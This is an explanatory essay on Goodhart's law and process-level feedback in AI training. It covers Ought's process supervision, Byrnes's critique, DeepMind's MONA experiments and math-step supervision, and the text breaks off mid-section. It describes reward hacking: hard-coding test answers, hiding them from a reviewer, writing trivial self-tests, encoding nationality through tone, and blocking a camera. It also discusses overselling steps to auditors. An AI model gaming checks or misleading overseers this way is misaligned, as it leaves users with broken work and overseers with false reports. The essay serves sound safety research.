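# Goodhart's law and process-level feedback in AI-assisted work

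## Goodhart's law and the difference between measuring results and measuring how they were reached

Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its goal once someone uses it to steer people or systems. The British economist Charles Goodhart stated it in 1975 about monetary policy. Writers on education, public administration and artificial intelligence have since applied it wherever a measurable proxy stands in for a goal that is harder to measure.

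AI training fits that description closely. In a common form of training, a language model (a program that reads and writes text) attempts a task many times, each attempt gets a score, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. The score often depends only on the result, such as whether the answer was right or the finished program ran. Because the score doesn't measure the method, the model can drift towards methods nobody wanted while the score keeps rising. Managers of people who work with AI tools have a similar problem, since they can count output far more easily than they can see how it was produced.

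One proposed remedy is process-level feedback, which gives whoever is improving the system or workflow information about how a result came about. But this feedback depends on measures of the process, and Goodhart's law applies to those too.

### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the money supply to control inflation. *Goodhart's law* (2018), an unsigned first-person account that appears to be by Goodhart, describes how each country picked the monetary aggregate (a measure of the money supply, such as cash plus certain bank deposits) that had so far shown the most stable relationship with national income in money terms. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The oil shock and the inflation of 1973–74 could explain some of that, but the breakdown seemed most extreme for the aggregates that central banks had chosen as targets.

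At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975, Goodhart said that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". His paper of that year, Goodhart (1975), *Problems of monetary management*, dealt with the British experience. Britain had changed its approach to monetary management in 1971, and in the opening of the reprint, Goodhart (1984), *Problems of Monetary Management*, he called the results troublesome. By his own account, he meant the law as a humorous aside and based it on limited observation, without deeper analysis. He described only a tendency, so people who cite the law as a theorem are claiming more than he did.

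According to the same account, authorities that set a target want to show that they met it, so they may change their own behaviour or ignore manipulation they notice. They can have as much interest in a flattering number as the people being measured. Popular versions of the law leave this point out.

Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied how to evaluate social programmes, formulated a similar law, arguably before Goodhart. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes his law, which holds that the more people use a quantitative social indicator for decisions, the more "subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes" it was meant to monitor. One of Campbell's examples was a government employment office. Staff rated on cases handled held hurried interviews that did little good. Staff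 rated on job placements worked on the easiest cases and neglected the people who most needed help. The work was distorted both by a measure of activity, cases handled, and by a measure of results, placements.

Most people now quote Goodhart's law in the words of the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, not those of Goodhart or Campbell. In 1997, writing about the auditing of British universities, she put it as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her version is blunter than Goodhart's because it omits his hedge and his reference to statistics. The accounting scholar Keith Hoskin had come close to her wording a year earlier in *The ‘awful idea of accountability’* (1996), where he gave the law as "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". FORRT's *Goodhart’s Law*, an entry in an open-science glossary, connects Strathern's sentence to examination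 performance.

Manheim (2020) points out in *Building Less Flawed Metrics* that Goodhart and Campbell were also looking at different problems. Campbell was interested in participants who exploit a metric. Goodhart had noticed a failure of inference, in which an economist estimates a relationship under one set of rules and the estimate no longer holds when the rules change. The difference matters for AI because a measure can fail in Goodhart's way even when nobody is trying to cheat.

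### Four ways for a measure and its goal to part

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms that go by the name Goodhart's law. In their set-up, a "regulator", such as a manager or a training algorithm, has a goal but can observe only a metric, and accepts whatever scores above some threshold.

The simplest failure, *regressional* Goodhart, requires no change in anyone's behaviour. An inexact metric equals the goal plus some noise, so selecting for a high metric also selects for noise. Height and basketball skill are correlated, for example, but, as Manheim notes, the few best players among very tall people are unlikely to be the very tallest, so a club that recruited by height alone would probably miss them. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this failure unavoidable, whatever the measure.

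*Extremal* Goodhart arises when selection pushes cases into a range where nobody has checked the relationship. Suppose a firm finds that, among staff who work between 30 and 45 hours a week, those who log more hours finish more work. If it then keeps only the contractors who log 80, it is relying on a pattern it never observed in exhausted people. The relationship may be a curve that looks straight in the ordinary range, or a different relationship may hold beyond some threshold. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds faster than it was designed for.

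In *causal* Goodhart, the regulator's own intervention breaks the link between the measure and the goal. Suppose a support manager sees that teams with few open tickets have satisfied customers. Good support work causes both, but the manager orders a script that closes every ticket older than thirty days. The script shortens the queue without any support work, so queue length becomes a poor measure of customer satisfaction. A subtler version comes from acting on a shared cause. If a teacher trains pupils in general test-taking skill, scores on two different tests may both rise, but the correlation between them will probably fall because that skill, which affects both scores, now varies less between pupils.

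*Adversarial* Goodhart requires other agents with their own goals. *Target Culture and How To Defeat It*, an essay from the social research foundation ISRF, recounts what Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood found when British hospitals had a target of seeing emergency patients within four hours. Hospitals drafted in extra emergency staff and cancelled operations elsewhere during the measurement period. They kept patients waiting in ambulances until managers were sure of seeing them within four hours of admission, and they put trolleys in hallways and reclassified them as beds. Manheim and Garrabrant would class this as a cobra effect, named after a supposed bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed them, because the incentive itself gave people the motive to manipulate the metric. They distinguish this from cases where an agent already has another aim and exploits a metric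 that the regulator was going to use anyway.

The four often occur together, and they can in AI training too. A training algorithm can produce regressional or extremal failures without any intentions, just by selecting strongly for a high score. If the model can also work out how it is scored and act on that, it begins to resemble the hospital manager.

### What a score of 4 is worth

The regressional case of Goodhart's law can be calculated exactly. Let V be the true value of a piece of work and E the error in measuring it, so that the measure is M = V + E. Suppose that V and E are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. If a manager picks a piece of work with M = 4, its expected true value is 2, because V and E each account for half of M on average.

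V and E enter the sum in the same way and have the same distribution, so on average neither accounts for more of the 4 than the other. The expected V is 2. The general formula for bell-shaped V and E with mean 0 gives the same answer:

expected V at M = m is m × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(E)) = 4 × 1/2 = 2

(If V and E had differently shaped distributions, the split could be uneven even if both had a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.) A score of 4 or more occurs about once in 430 cases, so a manager who picks the top scorer out of several hundred is in roughly this situation, where half of what made the winner stand out was error.

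The manager has still done well, since an expected value of 2 is far above the average of 0 and better than the 1 that goes with a score of 2. Selecting for higher scores widens the gap between score and expected value, but the expected value keeps rising. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) proves a version of this for cases where the goal and the error both have bell-shaped distributions and the goal varies more than the error. As the threshold for selection rises, the expected goal rises without limit, while the correlation between measure and goal among the selected cases falls to zero. The paper calls this the benign form of the law. Selecting harder does no harm, even though the measure no longer separates the good cases from the very good ones.

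Selecting for high scores can do harm when the errors have a heavy tail, meaning that enormous errors are much more common than under a bell curve. An extreme score is then far more likely to come from an enormous error than from great value. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's example, large errors also tend to go with low value, so the expected value of the goal falls towards its minimum as the score threshold rises. They call this strong Goodhart. A trick that earns full marks without accomplishing anything is roughly this kind of error.

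Nobody can tell from the score which of the two describes a given AI system, and Majka and El-Mhamdi themselves call for studies of how common heavy tails are in real applications. Maier, Maier and David (2025) are more pessimistic in *Take Goodhart Seriously*. They argue that training never satisfies its objective exactly and that developers cannot write down exactly what they want, so nobody can locate in advance the point at which further optimisation turns harmful. They conclude that developers need a principled limit on how hard they optimise general-purpose systems. Their claim that nobody can locate this point in advance is plausible, because the point depends on the extremes of an error that nobody observes. Their claim that the harmful regime is plausibly the default is weaker, because it rests on how narrow the conditions for a better outcome appear to be, and they have no measurement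 of how often real systems meet those conditions.

The bell-curve example also gives a statistical reason to look at process. If the manager gets a second reading of the same V, with an independent error of the same size, and it is also 4, the expected value rises from 2 to 8/3, or about 2.7. A record of how someone worked could provide that second reading. Majka and El-Mhamdi suggest combining several proxies for much the same reason. But the gain depends on the two errors being independent. If confident writing impresses both whoever grades the answer and whoever grades the reasoning, the second 4 raises the expected value much less, and if the two errors are identical, the expected value stays at 2.

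### A bug fix, a shortcut and a detector

An outcome metric measures only the final result, while a process metric measures how the work was done: the correctness of each step, the actions taken, and the resources used.

A developer asks an AI agent to repair a function that miscalculates invoices. Each attempt scores 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail. The honest approach is to find and correct the faulty rule, which is difficult and passes 70% of the time. The agent could instead write code that recognises the test invoices and returns the expected totals. This shortcut always passes, but the function still miscalculates real customers' invoices.

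If only the tests count, the honest fix has an expected score of 0.7 and the shortcut has a score of 1. Any procedure that raises the score will move towards the shortcut, whether it is a training algorithm or a person keeping whichever version does best. This is blind optimisation, which means raising an output score with no information about how it is rising. The developer sees an apparent improvement as the pass rate rises from 70% to 100%, while the share of attempts that repair the function falls from 70% to zero.

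Now add a process check. A reviewer, human or automated, reads the code and the steps that led to it, catches the shortcut with probability d, and deducts a penalty c on catching it. The expected score of the shortcut becomes 1 − d × c. The honest fix comes out ahead when

0.7 > 1 − d × c, that is, when d × c > 0.3

With a penalty of 1 and a detection rate of 50%, the shortcut's expected score is 0.5, so the honest fix scores higher again. This supports process feedback, because a check that misses half of all cheating is still enough to reverse the incentive.

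The agent might also produce a better-disguised variant, say one that hides the expected totals in a configuration file, and the reviewer might catch that only 20% of the time.

| Approach | Chance of detection | Expected score with c = 1 | Repairs the function? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest fix | none | 0.7 | 70% of the time |
| Plain shortcut | 50% | 0.5 | never |
| Disguised shortcut | 20% | 0.8 | never |

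The disguised shortcut ranks highest. The function is just as broken as it was before the check existed, and the developer now has a harder time finding the reason.

A larger penalty can make the honest fix score higher only if the reviewer flags disguised cheating more often than honest work. With a detection rate d of 20% and no false accusations, any penalty c above 1.5 is enough. But real reviewers also make false accusations. If the reviewer wrongly flags the honest fix with probability f, its expected score drops to 0.7 − f × c, and the condition becomes (d − f) × c > 0.3. With d at 20% and f at 10%, the penalty has to exceed 3, which lowers the honest fix's expected score to below 0.4.

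The number of variants the search tries also matters. Suppose, for illustration, that the detection rates of different shortcuts are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. With c = 1, a shortcut beats the honest fix whenever its detection rate is below 30%, so a shortcut picked at random has a 30% chance of beating it. The chance that at least one does is 83% among five shortcuts and 97% among ten. More optimisation pressure (how hard the training, selection or incentives push on the measure) therefore makes it more likely that the search finds a shortcut that beats the honest fix. The reviewer's average detection rate, 50% in this example, is the wrong figure for a developer to report, because training will settle on the shortcut that the reviewer catches least.

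Better tests could also prevent the shortcut. If the developer kept some invoices hidden, the shortcut would fail on them, and no one would have to read the agent's steps. Manheim recommends secrecy as a defence against gaming, along with randomising, diversifying and choosing metrics after the fact. For an invoice function, a hidden test is probably cheaper and harder to fool than a reviewer. Process feedback is worth the effort when good hidden tests are unavailable, for instance because the result takes years to show or because no one can write down what a correct result looks like. The incentive to cheat also depends on the difficulty of the task, and is largest on tasks that the system can barely do. If the honest fix passed 95% of the time, the threshold for d × c would fall from 0.3 to 0.05, and even the disguised shortcut would do worse than the honest fix.

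### Reward, monitor or target

All of this arithmetic assumes that whatever the reviewer finds goes into the score, but it doesn't have to. The same information can serve as a training reward, as a monitor that informs people, or as a performance target, and how strongly Goodhart's law applies depends on the use.

When process information is used as a training reward, it becomes part of the number that shapes the model, like the penalty c above. The advantage is that training corrects the model automatically on every attempt, but it also favours whatever the reviewer overlooks. The research organisation Ought made a related proposal that people directly supervise a system's reasoning steps, in a form they can understand, as well as its results.

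A monitor is a person or program that reads the trajectory, the full record of an agent's steps and tool calls, and flags problems for people to deal with. The score still comes from the tests alone, so the model is as free as before to learn the shortcut. But nothing now favours a disguised shortcut over a plain one, so even a weak detector is useful. If the agent takes the plain shortcut on twenty tasks and the monitor has an independent 50% chance of catching each one, the odds that it misses all twenty are about one in a million. Even at a 20% detection rate, it misses all twenty only about 1% of the time. A reward has to make cheating score worse than honest work on average, but a monitor only has to reveal the habit once for somebody to repair the tests. A false alarm takes some of a reader's time but doesn't change an honest fix's score. This advantage lasts only as long as people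 don't use the flags for selection. A developer who repeatedly retrains a model until the monitor stops flagging it is also optimising against the monitor, only more slowly.

People subject to performance targets can read the rules and discuss them with each other. Manheim describes a teacher who notices that students who ask questions learn more, and so announces that part of the grade will depend on the number of questions asked. Students then ask so many questions that it gets in the way of learning. Compulsory attendance has a similar weakness if the students it brings in sleep through the class. Both are process metrics, and both looked sound until something depended on them. In software, the usual temptation is to count lines of code, which is easier than judging how well the code performs. Similarly, some recent leaderboards rank employees by how many tokens they use. Tokens are the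 small units of text that language models read and write, and that providers bill for.

Manheim advises anyone who sets such a target to imagine, before adopting it, how the people under it would game it. Keeping a metric secret or changing it at random makes gaming harder, but he warns that staff who do not know what their employer is judging them on have less reason to trust the result and less chance to learn from it.

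The same record can serve all three uses, and it can shift from one to another without anyone quite deciding that it should. For example, a team lead might start reading agent logs to find out why builds keep failing. A year later, engineers' appraisals include the number of flagged runs, and the engineers have begun to split risky runs into pieces too small to flag.

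## Approving each step in advance instead of rewarding results

The developer in the invoice example kept the test score and added a process check. In *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (Ought, 2022), Stuhlmüller and Byun argue for the more radical step of dropping the score for results altogether. They place AI systems on a spectrum. At the outcome end, a developer optimises a whole system for its final result and lets the parts become whatever produces it. At the process end, the developer divides the task into steps that people can understand and supervises each step directly.

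People already rely on process for work they can't try out first. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to deploy correctly because they understood the plan and each module, not because they had watched similar telescopes deploy.

Ought gives literature review as an example of a task that AI could do this way. Suppose someone wants to know whether iron supplements would help her. She first specifies what kind of iron she means, what benefits she hopes for, and how she will decide. Then she searches for papers and checks whether each one addresses her question, involves people like her, is a randomised trial or a meta-analysis of trials, and has an acceptable risk of bias. She discards every study that fails a check and combines the rest into an answer. If no study passes, she broadens the question and searches again.

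An AI system that followed this procedure could have a component for each step, trained on people's demonstrations of that step or their feedback on it. Training the system this way would not require anyone to find out whether the iron helped. An outcome-based system would go straight from question to answer and might learn from users' ratings, which would teach it to write reviews that users like.

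Stuhlmüller and Byun first argue that supervising steps works where results come too late or never, as in long-range forecasting, policy and theoretical research. Developers can easily collect data on what happens within 30 minutes, but hardly any on what happens over 30 years, so training on outcomes favours short-term skills. Supervising steps requires somebody to break a long task into short ones that each make sense alone, which Stuhlmüller and Byun call the fundamental problem.

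They also argue that a system trained without an outcome measure has none to game. That is correct, but Goodhart's law still applies to the supervisor's judgement of each step, so their name for the approach, "safety by construction", overstates what the argument shows.

Stuhlmüller and Byun acknowledge that the history of machine learning is "the bitter lesson of outcomes winning". Programs for vision and language began as structured systems with human-designed parts, and end-to-end training replaced them. In 2022 nobody knew how to make the structured versions competitive on standard benchmarks. A developer who tracks an overall metric can almost always raise it by letting the parts adjust to one another, but then the parts no longer do what their labels suggest. For example, MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, has a component that looks like a model of the game. Because training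 tunes all the components together to predict and earn reward, that component need not represent anything a person could interpret.

Stuhlmüller and Byun hope that a process-based system could protect itself by having one component reject any change that improves results but makes the system harder to understand. A commenter on the essay asked why the system's maintainers would install such a rule when they would be under strong pressure to optimise for results. The objection seems right to me for commercial products with a clear metric, but it has less force for the iron question, where no good outcome metric exists. Another commenter doubted that a complicated process is easier to make safe. Knowing what outcome a system was optimising for, and in what environment, may be a better guide to its failures than thousands of lines of human-written code.

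### The hidden work between visible steps

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes raised a more basic objection in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA* (2023). He imagines an AI that has to design a cheaper lidar, the laser sensor that some cars use to measure distances. The AI repeatedly thinks for a while and then prints a proposed step, and supervisors audit a random selection of the printouts. This supposedly lets them see how the AI works, because it does what the printouts describe.

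But each printout is itself the outcome of a black-box process, the thinking that came before it. Byrnes calls the label "process-based" almost a shell game, because it presents a hope as a plan: people would audit the printouts and hope that these describe everything important that happens.

His objection applies to the literature review too. Suppose the system reports that a study has a low risk of bias and gives sensible reasons. It may have examined the methods, or it may have learned that supervisors rarely question studies from famous journals and made up reasons to fit the verdict. The supervisor can't tell which from the report. A verdict on one study is a step in the review, but it is also the final result of the computation that produced it, so whether it counts as process or outcome depends on how large a unit of work is being considered.

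Ought's partial answer is to limit hidden computation and intermediate information that people cannot interpret. Smaller steps give a model less room to do anything unseen. Byrnes is open to this, but he thinks an AI limited this much would also be unable to do much useful work. His objection defeats the claim that supervisors can see how the work happens, but judging the steps may still be better than judging the result.

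### Karnofsky's version

Byrnes came to understand the idea differently after an exchange of comments with Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. In the version he attributes to Karnofsky, supervisors control which events can affect the AI's training and don't need to see how it thinks.

Suppose an AI is helping to design an aeroplane. It works out its next step in a closed environment, with no internet access and nobody to talk to. This may take five hours, in a form no human can follow. It then proposes a step, such as emailing a bolt supplier to ask what tempering temperature the factory uses. For a small fraction of proposals, supervisors halt everything and judge whether sending the email looks reasonable. Their judgement becomes the training signal for only the work the AI has done since completing the previous step. If the AI sends the email,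 the supplier's reply does not affect the reward for deciding to send it.

The procedure is meant to prevent bad habits from growing unnoticed. Suppose the AI hints in an email to a supplier that a large order is coming, gets a faster answer, and the project goes better. A developer who rewards the project's success unknowingly reinforces the hint, and over many projects the AI may become steadily more manipulative. In Karnofsky's version, the project's success is never part of the training signal, so training reinforces the hint only if auditors read the email in advance and approve of it.

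Byrnes agrees that approving each step in advance solves the problem it addresses. He doubts that it helps with an AI that behaves well throughout training and pursues some other goal when it gets a good opportunity. Karnofsky is more hopeful, because he thinks such goals are less likely to arise if training has never reinforced the pursuit of unintended outcomes.

### How MONA assigns credit

In January 2025 Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind turned much the same idea into a training method, myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval (MONA), and tested it. Byrnes later added the acronym to the title of his essay. Their paper, *MONA* (2025), appeared that year in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning.

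The usual method of training by trial and score is reinforcement learning. It credits an action with the reward it earns at once plus the rewards expected at every later step, with distant rewards often counting for less. If r₁ is the reward for the current step, r₂ the reward for the next one, and γ a discount factor between 0 and 1, the credit for the current step is the expected value of

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

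The later terms make long-range planning possible. A chess program gets no reward when it sacrifices its queen, but if it wins ten moves later, the sacrifice gets credit. An action that sets up an exploit gets credit in the same way.

MONA removes the later terms and adds an overseer's approval, a₁:

r₁ + a₁

The overseer estimates how much a step improves the prospects for the rest of the task, without looking at what happens next. Although the optimisation is short-sighted, an agent can still learn to carry out long plans, because an overseer who sees the point of an early move will approve of it. In a blog post also called *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah describe this as getting foresight from the reward instead of from the optimisation.

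Farquhar and colleagues prove that when a MONA agent chooses an action, it could gain from influencing the immediate state, the immediate reward and the approval, but not from influencing any later state or reward. An ordinary agent could gain from influencing later states and rewards as well. Because the MONA agent could gain from influencing the approval, it still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the current step.

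The method therefore targets what the paper calls multi-step reward hacking, in which an exploit needs at least two steps to earn reward. The invoice shortcut takes only one step, so MONA wouldn't prevent it.

### An agent that writes its own tests

In a coding experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, an agent can influence how it is graded. The agent, built on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash model, gets a programming problem in ordinary language, writes ten tests for it, and then writes code to solve it. Its score depends on how many of its own tests the code passes.

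The researchers started from a public collection of simple Python exercises, removed ambiguous and faulty problems and generated new ones. This gave them 1,149 problems, 649 for training and 500 for evaluation, each with ten to twenty reliable tests that the agent never saw. A second, fixed copy of the model rated the agent's own tests. A test earned 1 point if its input was valid and its expected answer correct, 0.3 if only one of these held, and 0 otherwise. The rater didn't assess whether the tests covered the problem well. The researchers left this gap on purpose to imitate work that people can only partly evaluate, where the AI helps to define success.

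The rating counted for a tenth as much as the score for the code. With these weights, a small example shows how the two methods differ. Suppose the rater gives full marks both to a thorough set of tests and to a trivial one. The agent's code passes 60% of the thorough tests and all of the trivial ones. Leaving out discounting and some small penalties, the credit for writing the tests is:

| Tests | Rating of the tests | Later score for the code | Ordinary credit | MONA credit |
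|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Trivial | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.1 |

Ordinary training pushes the agent towards trivial tests because they make the next step easier, while MONA gives them no advantage. If the rater also noticed poor coverage and marked the trivial tests down slightly, MONA would favour the thorough ones. Ordinary training would still favour the trivial ones unless the deduction exceeded 0.4, and the whole rating is worth only 0.1. Approval in MONA only has to rank the options correctly, whereas in ordinary training it has to outweigh the later reward from the exploit.

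The researchers trained agents ten times with each method. Both methods used the same ratings and scores, and differed only in whether the code's score could influence how the agent learned to write tests. The researchers also prompted the model to act as a bad programmer, because it already solved such problems too well for training to show any improvement. They acknowledge that this considerable change probably affected what the agents explored.

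Both agents improved for the first 300 to 400 training steps, but the ordinary agent's tests tended to be narrower. On a problem about capitalising the first and last letter of every word in a string, all its test inputs were single words or empty, while the MONA agent included whole sentences. After about 500 steps the ordinary agent was clearly cheating. When asked to sort a list of numbers, it wrote the same test ten times, with the numbers 1 to 5 already in order, and then a function that returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent sorted the list. Later the ordinary agent settled on repeating one test ten times and returning a constant.

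The ordinary agent scored higher than the MONA agent on the measure used in training but did worse on the hidden tests. Farquhar and colleagues show these results as curves without exact scores, so the direction of the difference is clearer than its size.

The rater judged the tests before either agent wrote any code, so both agents had process feedback, but the ordinary agent still cheated. Scoring each step is therefore not enough if later rewards can still affect how the agent learns to take earlier steps. Farquhar and colleagues make the same point about process supervision in general, including the kind researchers have tried on mathematics problems.

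The experiment provides less evidence of how well approval guides an agent. The rater gave no credit for coverage, so the MONA agent's broader tests probably came from habits the model already had, which training no longer weakened. Some agents also found a one-step cheat, a long chain of conditions that returned the expected answer for each test. The cheat wasn't worthwhile in the final set-up because the researchers deducted 0.002 points for every character of code, a penalty that isn't part of MONA.

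### Two other environments and a follow-up

In the loan experiment, an agent had to summarise an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decide from the summary alone. Ordinary training taught it to convey nationality through the summary's tone, while the MONA agent scored about as well as possible without that information. In the third environment, a small grid called Camera Dropbox, an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole. Ordinary training taught it to block the camera watching the hole and push in two boxes, but MONA training did not.

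Two observations suggest that MONA did not work merely because its agents never found the exploits. In the coding experiment, both MONA and ordinary agents tried the cheat during training, but only the ordinary agents adopted it. In the grid experiment, the researchers also started one set of runs with an agent that always blocked the camera, and MONA trained the habit out of it. They also report a failed experiment, an auction game in which they expected ordinary training to teach agents to collude. The agents tried several ways of signalling to each other but never settled into collusion, so MONA had nothing to prevent.

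The loan experiment also shows how easily a developer can undo the protection. An obvious way to judge a summary is to have a fixed model make the loan decision from it and then score that decision. When the researchers used this score as the approval, the approval became an outcome metric. The agent learned to write summaries whose tone steered the fixed model, and nationality influenced the decisions again. Farquhar and colleagues therefore insist that an overseer judge whether a step seems good without observing what it leads to. Even using a prediction market to set the approval could cause trouble, because traders might spot the hidden signal, correctly forecast a high score and bid the approval up, even though no human understood why.

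In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), a follow-up to the grid experiment, independent researcher Nathan Heath reports that ordinary training ended with reward hacking in 91.5% of cases and intended behaviour in 7.7%. With MONA, the figures were 0.0% and 99.9%. Heath took these figures from results the original team had released, without rerunning the training at full length, so they confirm what the team reported but are not an independent replication.

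In the original grid, the researchers calculated approval from an agent that already solved the task in the intended way, which no real overseer has. Heath's own contribution was to replace that agent with two simple classifiers he trained. One estimated how likely an action was to belong to intended behaviour, the other how likely it was to belong to cheating, and he used the difference as the approval. His best agent never cheated, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time.

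That is weak evidence of safety because, as Heath points out, an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat. The best run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and he ran most configurations only once. With longer training, the agent might have become competent, or the cheating might have returned. His results leave open the main practical question of whether imperfect approval can teach an agent to do the job.

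### How much ability the method gives up

Byrnes expects the loss of capability to be very large, possibly so large that a highly advanced AI trained this way could do nothing significant. He asks readers to imagine an employee who writes every email believing that the world will end the moment she presses "send", and that her boss will then judge the email on how sensible it looks. She isn't trying to advance the project at all, and her emails help only because her boss can recognise a helpful email.

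Often the boss can't judge a step in advance. An email asking the bolt supplier about tempering temperature may be exactly what the aeroplane needs, but an auditor would have to know a great deal about the design to realise this. To train the AI to propose the email, she would have to not only find it reasonable but also prefer it to perhaps a million similar proposals that lead nowhere. Byrnes thinks that in the extreme case she would have to redo much of the project herself.

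Requests for information are also hard to judge. Suppose the AI proposes to buy a laser safety standard for $225 because it is unsure of the rules. The auditor can judge whether she would be unsure, but she can't tell whether the AI is. Training will therefore favour requests that look like sensible ways to resolve uncertainty, whether or not the AI is actually unsure.

Farquhar and colleagues accept that an agent trained with MONA will, almost by definition, earn less of the measured reward than one trained in the ordinary way. Their example, which Byrnes also uses, is move 37 in the second game that DeepMind's AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol. It looked like a blunder to expert players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably have rejected it, so an agent trained with MONA would have had difficulty finding it. But Go has a perfect outcome metric, so a baffling move that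 wins is a good move. Where the reward is imperfect, a baffling plan with a high score may be a brilliant discovery or an exploit, and the overseer may be unable to tell which. Farquhar and colleagues are willing to give up the discoveries to avoid the exploits, but only in systems far more capable than people. For the systems of early 2025, they advise against using MONA and recommend better monitoring instead.

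They also give a theoretical argument that the agent need not do worse than its overseer. Suppose the approval for each action reflects how well an expert would do if she took over from there. An agent that always chooses the action with the highest immediate reward plus approval will then do at least as well as the expert on the measured reward, because it can always do what she would do and does something else only when that scores higher. With perfect approval, it would do as well as the best possible agent.

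The theorem assumes that the overseer's approval correctly values every situation the project could reach, including situations deep into a design that the overseer has not followed. Byrnes's argument rests on the auditor lacking that knowledge. The theorem's assumption is at least roughly reasonable for short tasks whose history an overseer can read in full. For a project that lasts months, I think Byrnes has the better argument, and experiments with two-step tasks can't refute it. However, he has in mind future systems that learn somewhat as a human brain does, and he warns that his conclusion may not carry over to language models. He thinks that approving each step in advance might not have hurt the performance of the AI of 2023, and might even have improved it.

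A developer can also accept some risk in exchange for a more capable agent by counting rewards from the next few steps and using approval for everything beyond them. In the grid, counting more steps (a longer horizon) tended to improve performance but made the agent more likely to block the camera. When the researchers added moderate noise to the approval, they could still find a horizon at which the agent did well without cheating. They could also safely use a longer horizon when blocking the camera took more boxes. In practice, a safe horizon is hard to choose because nobody knows how many steps an undiscovered exploit needs.

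### Steps that only look good

Byrnes also argues that the method trains an AI to propose steps that appear better than they are, because auditors will give higher marks to a proposal with a convincing explanation. He expects the explanations to become more elaborate, then subtly manipulative, and finally false wherever the auditors can't check. This is the same problem as the disguised shortcut, with an auditor in place of the code reviewer.

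Karnofsky replies that overselling a proposal is not the kind of habit that leads to an AI escaping human control. Byrnes accepts this. An AI that has learned to flatter its auditors is a nuisance, but it has not learned to acquire money or influence in the outside world, because training never rewarded it for what happened there.

Farquhar, Lindner and Shah defend MONA on similar grounds. They consider one-step exploits easier to detect, because an agent has less room to tamper with the evaluation in a single action. They also consider them less dangerous, because developers can choose steps too small to do much damage. They expect these exploits typically to result in useless behaviour. This makes disasters less of a worry, but useless behaviour is still a significant problem for someone who wants a reliable literature review.

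A reader of their post asked whether such training wouldn't produce actions that please the judges but accomplish nothing. A reply, apparently from Shah, gives the example of an agent booking a restaurant table. An inattentive overseer may approve a click on the menu instead of the booking link. But she can see the task's history, so at the next step she will approve going back, and she is unlikely to repeat the mistake right away. The agent is somewhat inefficient but still books the table. The reply also suggests showing the overseer the immediate effect of each click, which would prevent many silly errors without bringing back long-range exploits.

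The example works because a wrong click shows on the next screen. If a system wrongly rates a study of iron supplements as free of bias, the next screen won't reveal the error, and it will go into the final answer. Step approval therefore seems most trustworthy when mistakes soon become visible, but Ought mainly wanted it for tasks where they don't. Another commenter proposed having AI debaters point out the flaws in each step to a human judge, who would mark down any step she couldn't follow. That might help, but the commenter offered no experiment to test it.

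In the grid, short-sighted agents with no approval often failed to solve the task, but they cheated less than agents whose approval was very noisy. The likely reason is regressional Goodhart, as errors in the approval happened to favour some actions that led to the camera.

The size of the steps affects both of Byrnes's concerns. Farquhar and colleagues advise developers to make each step as large as they can accurately judge. If the steps are larger, the agent could deceive the overseer within a single step. If they are smaller, the overseer must judge fragments whose value depends on a plan she may not know, like the auditor reading the email about bolts. Farquhar and colleagues say that keeping steps short enough may severely constrain strongly superhuman systems, but they don't know how severely.

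## Marking the steps or the answer in mathematics problems

Supervising a model's steps works only if the supervisor can tell good steps from bad ones, which is usually possible in mathematics. A program can also check the final answer. Researchers at DeepMind in 2022 and OpenAI in 2023 therefore used mathematics problems for the first detailed comparisons of outcome supervision, which trains a model on judgements of its final answers, and process supervision, which trains it on judgements of its steps. Today's models do far better on these problems, so the scores are out of date, but the experiments still show what models learn from each kind of feedback.

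### A right answer from two mistakes

A jacket costs £80. The shop takes 25% off and adds £5 for delivery. The discount is £20, so the customer pays £65. Suppose that a model writes this instead:

1. 25% off means £25 off.
2. £80 − £25 = £55.
3. Delivery costs £5 there and £5 back, so £10.
4. £55 + £10 = £65.

Step 1 takes off £5 too much and step 3 adds £5 too much, so the errors cancel and the answer is right.

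Under outcome supervision, a program compares £65 with the answer key and marks the solution correct. If the developer then trains the model on its own solutions that were marked correct, the model learns to treat 25% as £25. On a £120 jacket the same method gives £105, but the right price is £95. Suppose that 60% of the model's solutions are sound, 10% contain errors that cancel out and 30% end in a wrong answer. Keeping only the solutions with right answers removes the 30% but leaves all those with cancelling errors, so their share rises from 10% to 14%.

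Under process supervision, a marker reads from the top and rejects step 1. In both experiments described below, markers looked only for the first mistake, so they would not have reached step 3. But one rejected step is enough for the solution to count as incorrect, and it gives the model the location of the first mistake. Step marks are also fairer to a solution whose reasoning is correct but whose last line contains a slip, such as £60 + £5 = £66. An answer check gives that solution zero, the same mark it gives complete nonsense.

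### School problems at DeepMind

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, used GSM8K, a public set of school word problems with whole-number answers. They trained the same 70-billion-parameter base model in several ways and tested each version on 1,319 problems.

In the most outcome-based version, the model started with five worked examples in its prompt, wrote 96 solutions to every training problem, and trained on those that reached the right answer. It repeated this for up to five rounds. In the most process-based version, the model learned to imitate the step-by-step solutions people had written for the collection.

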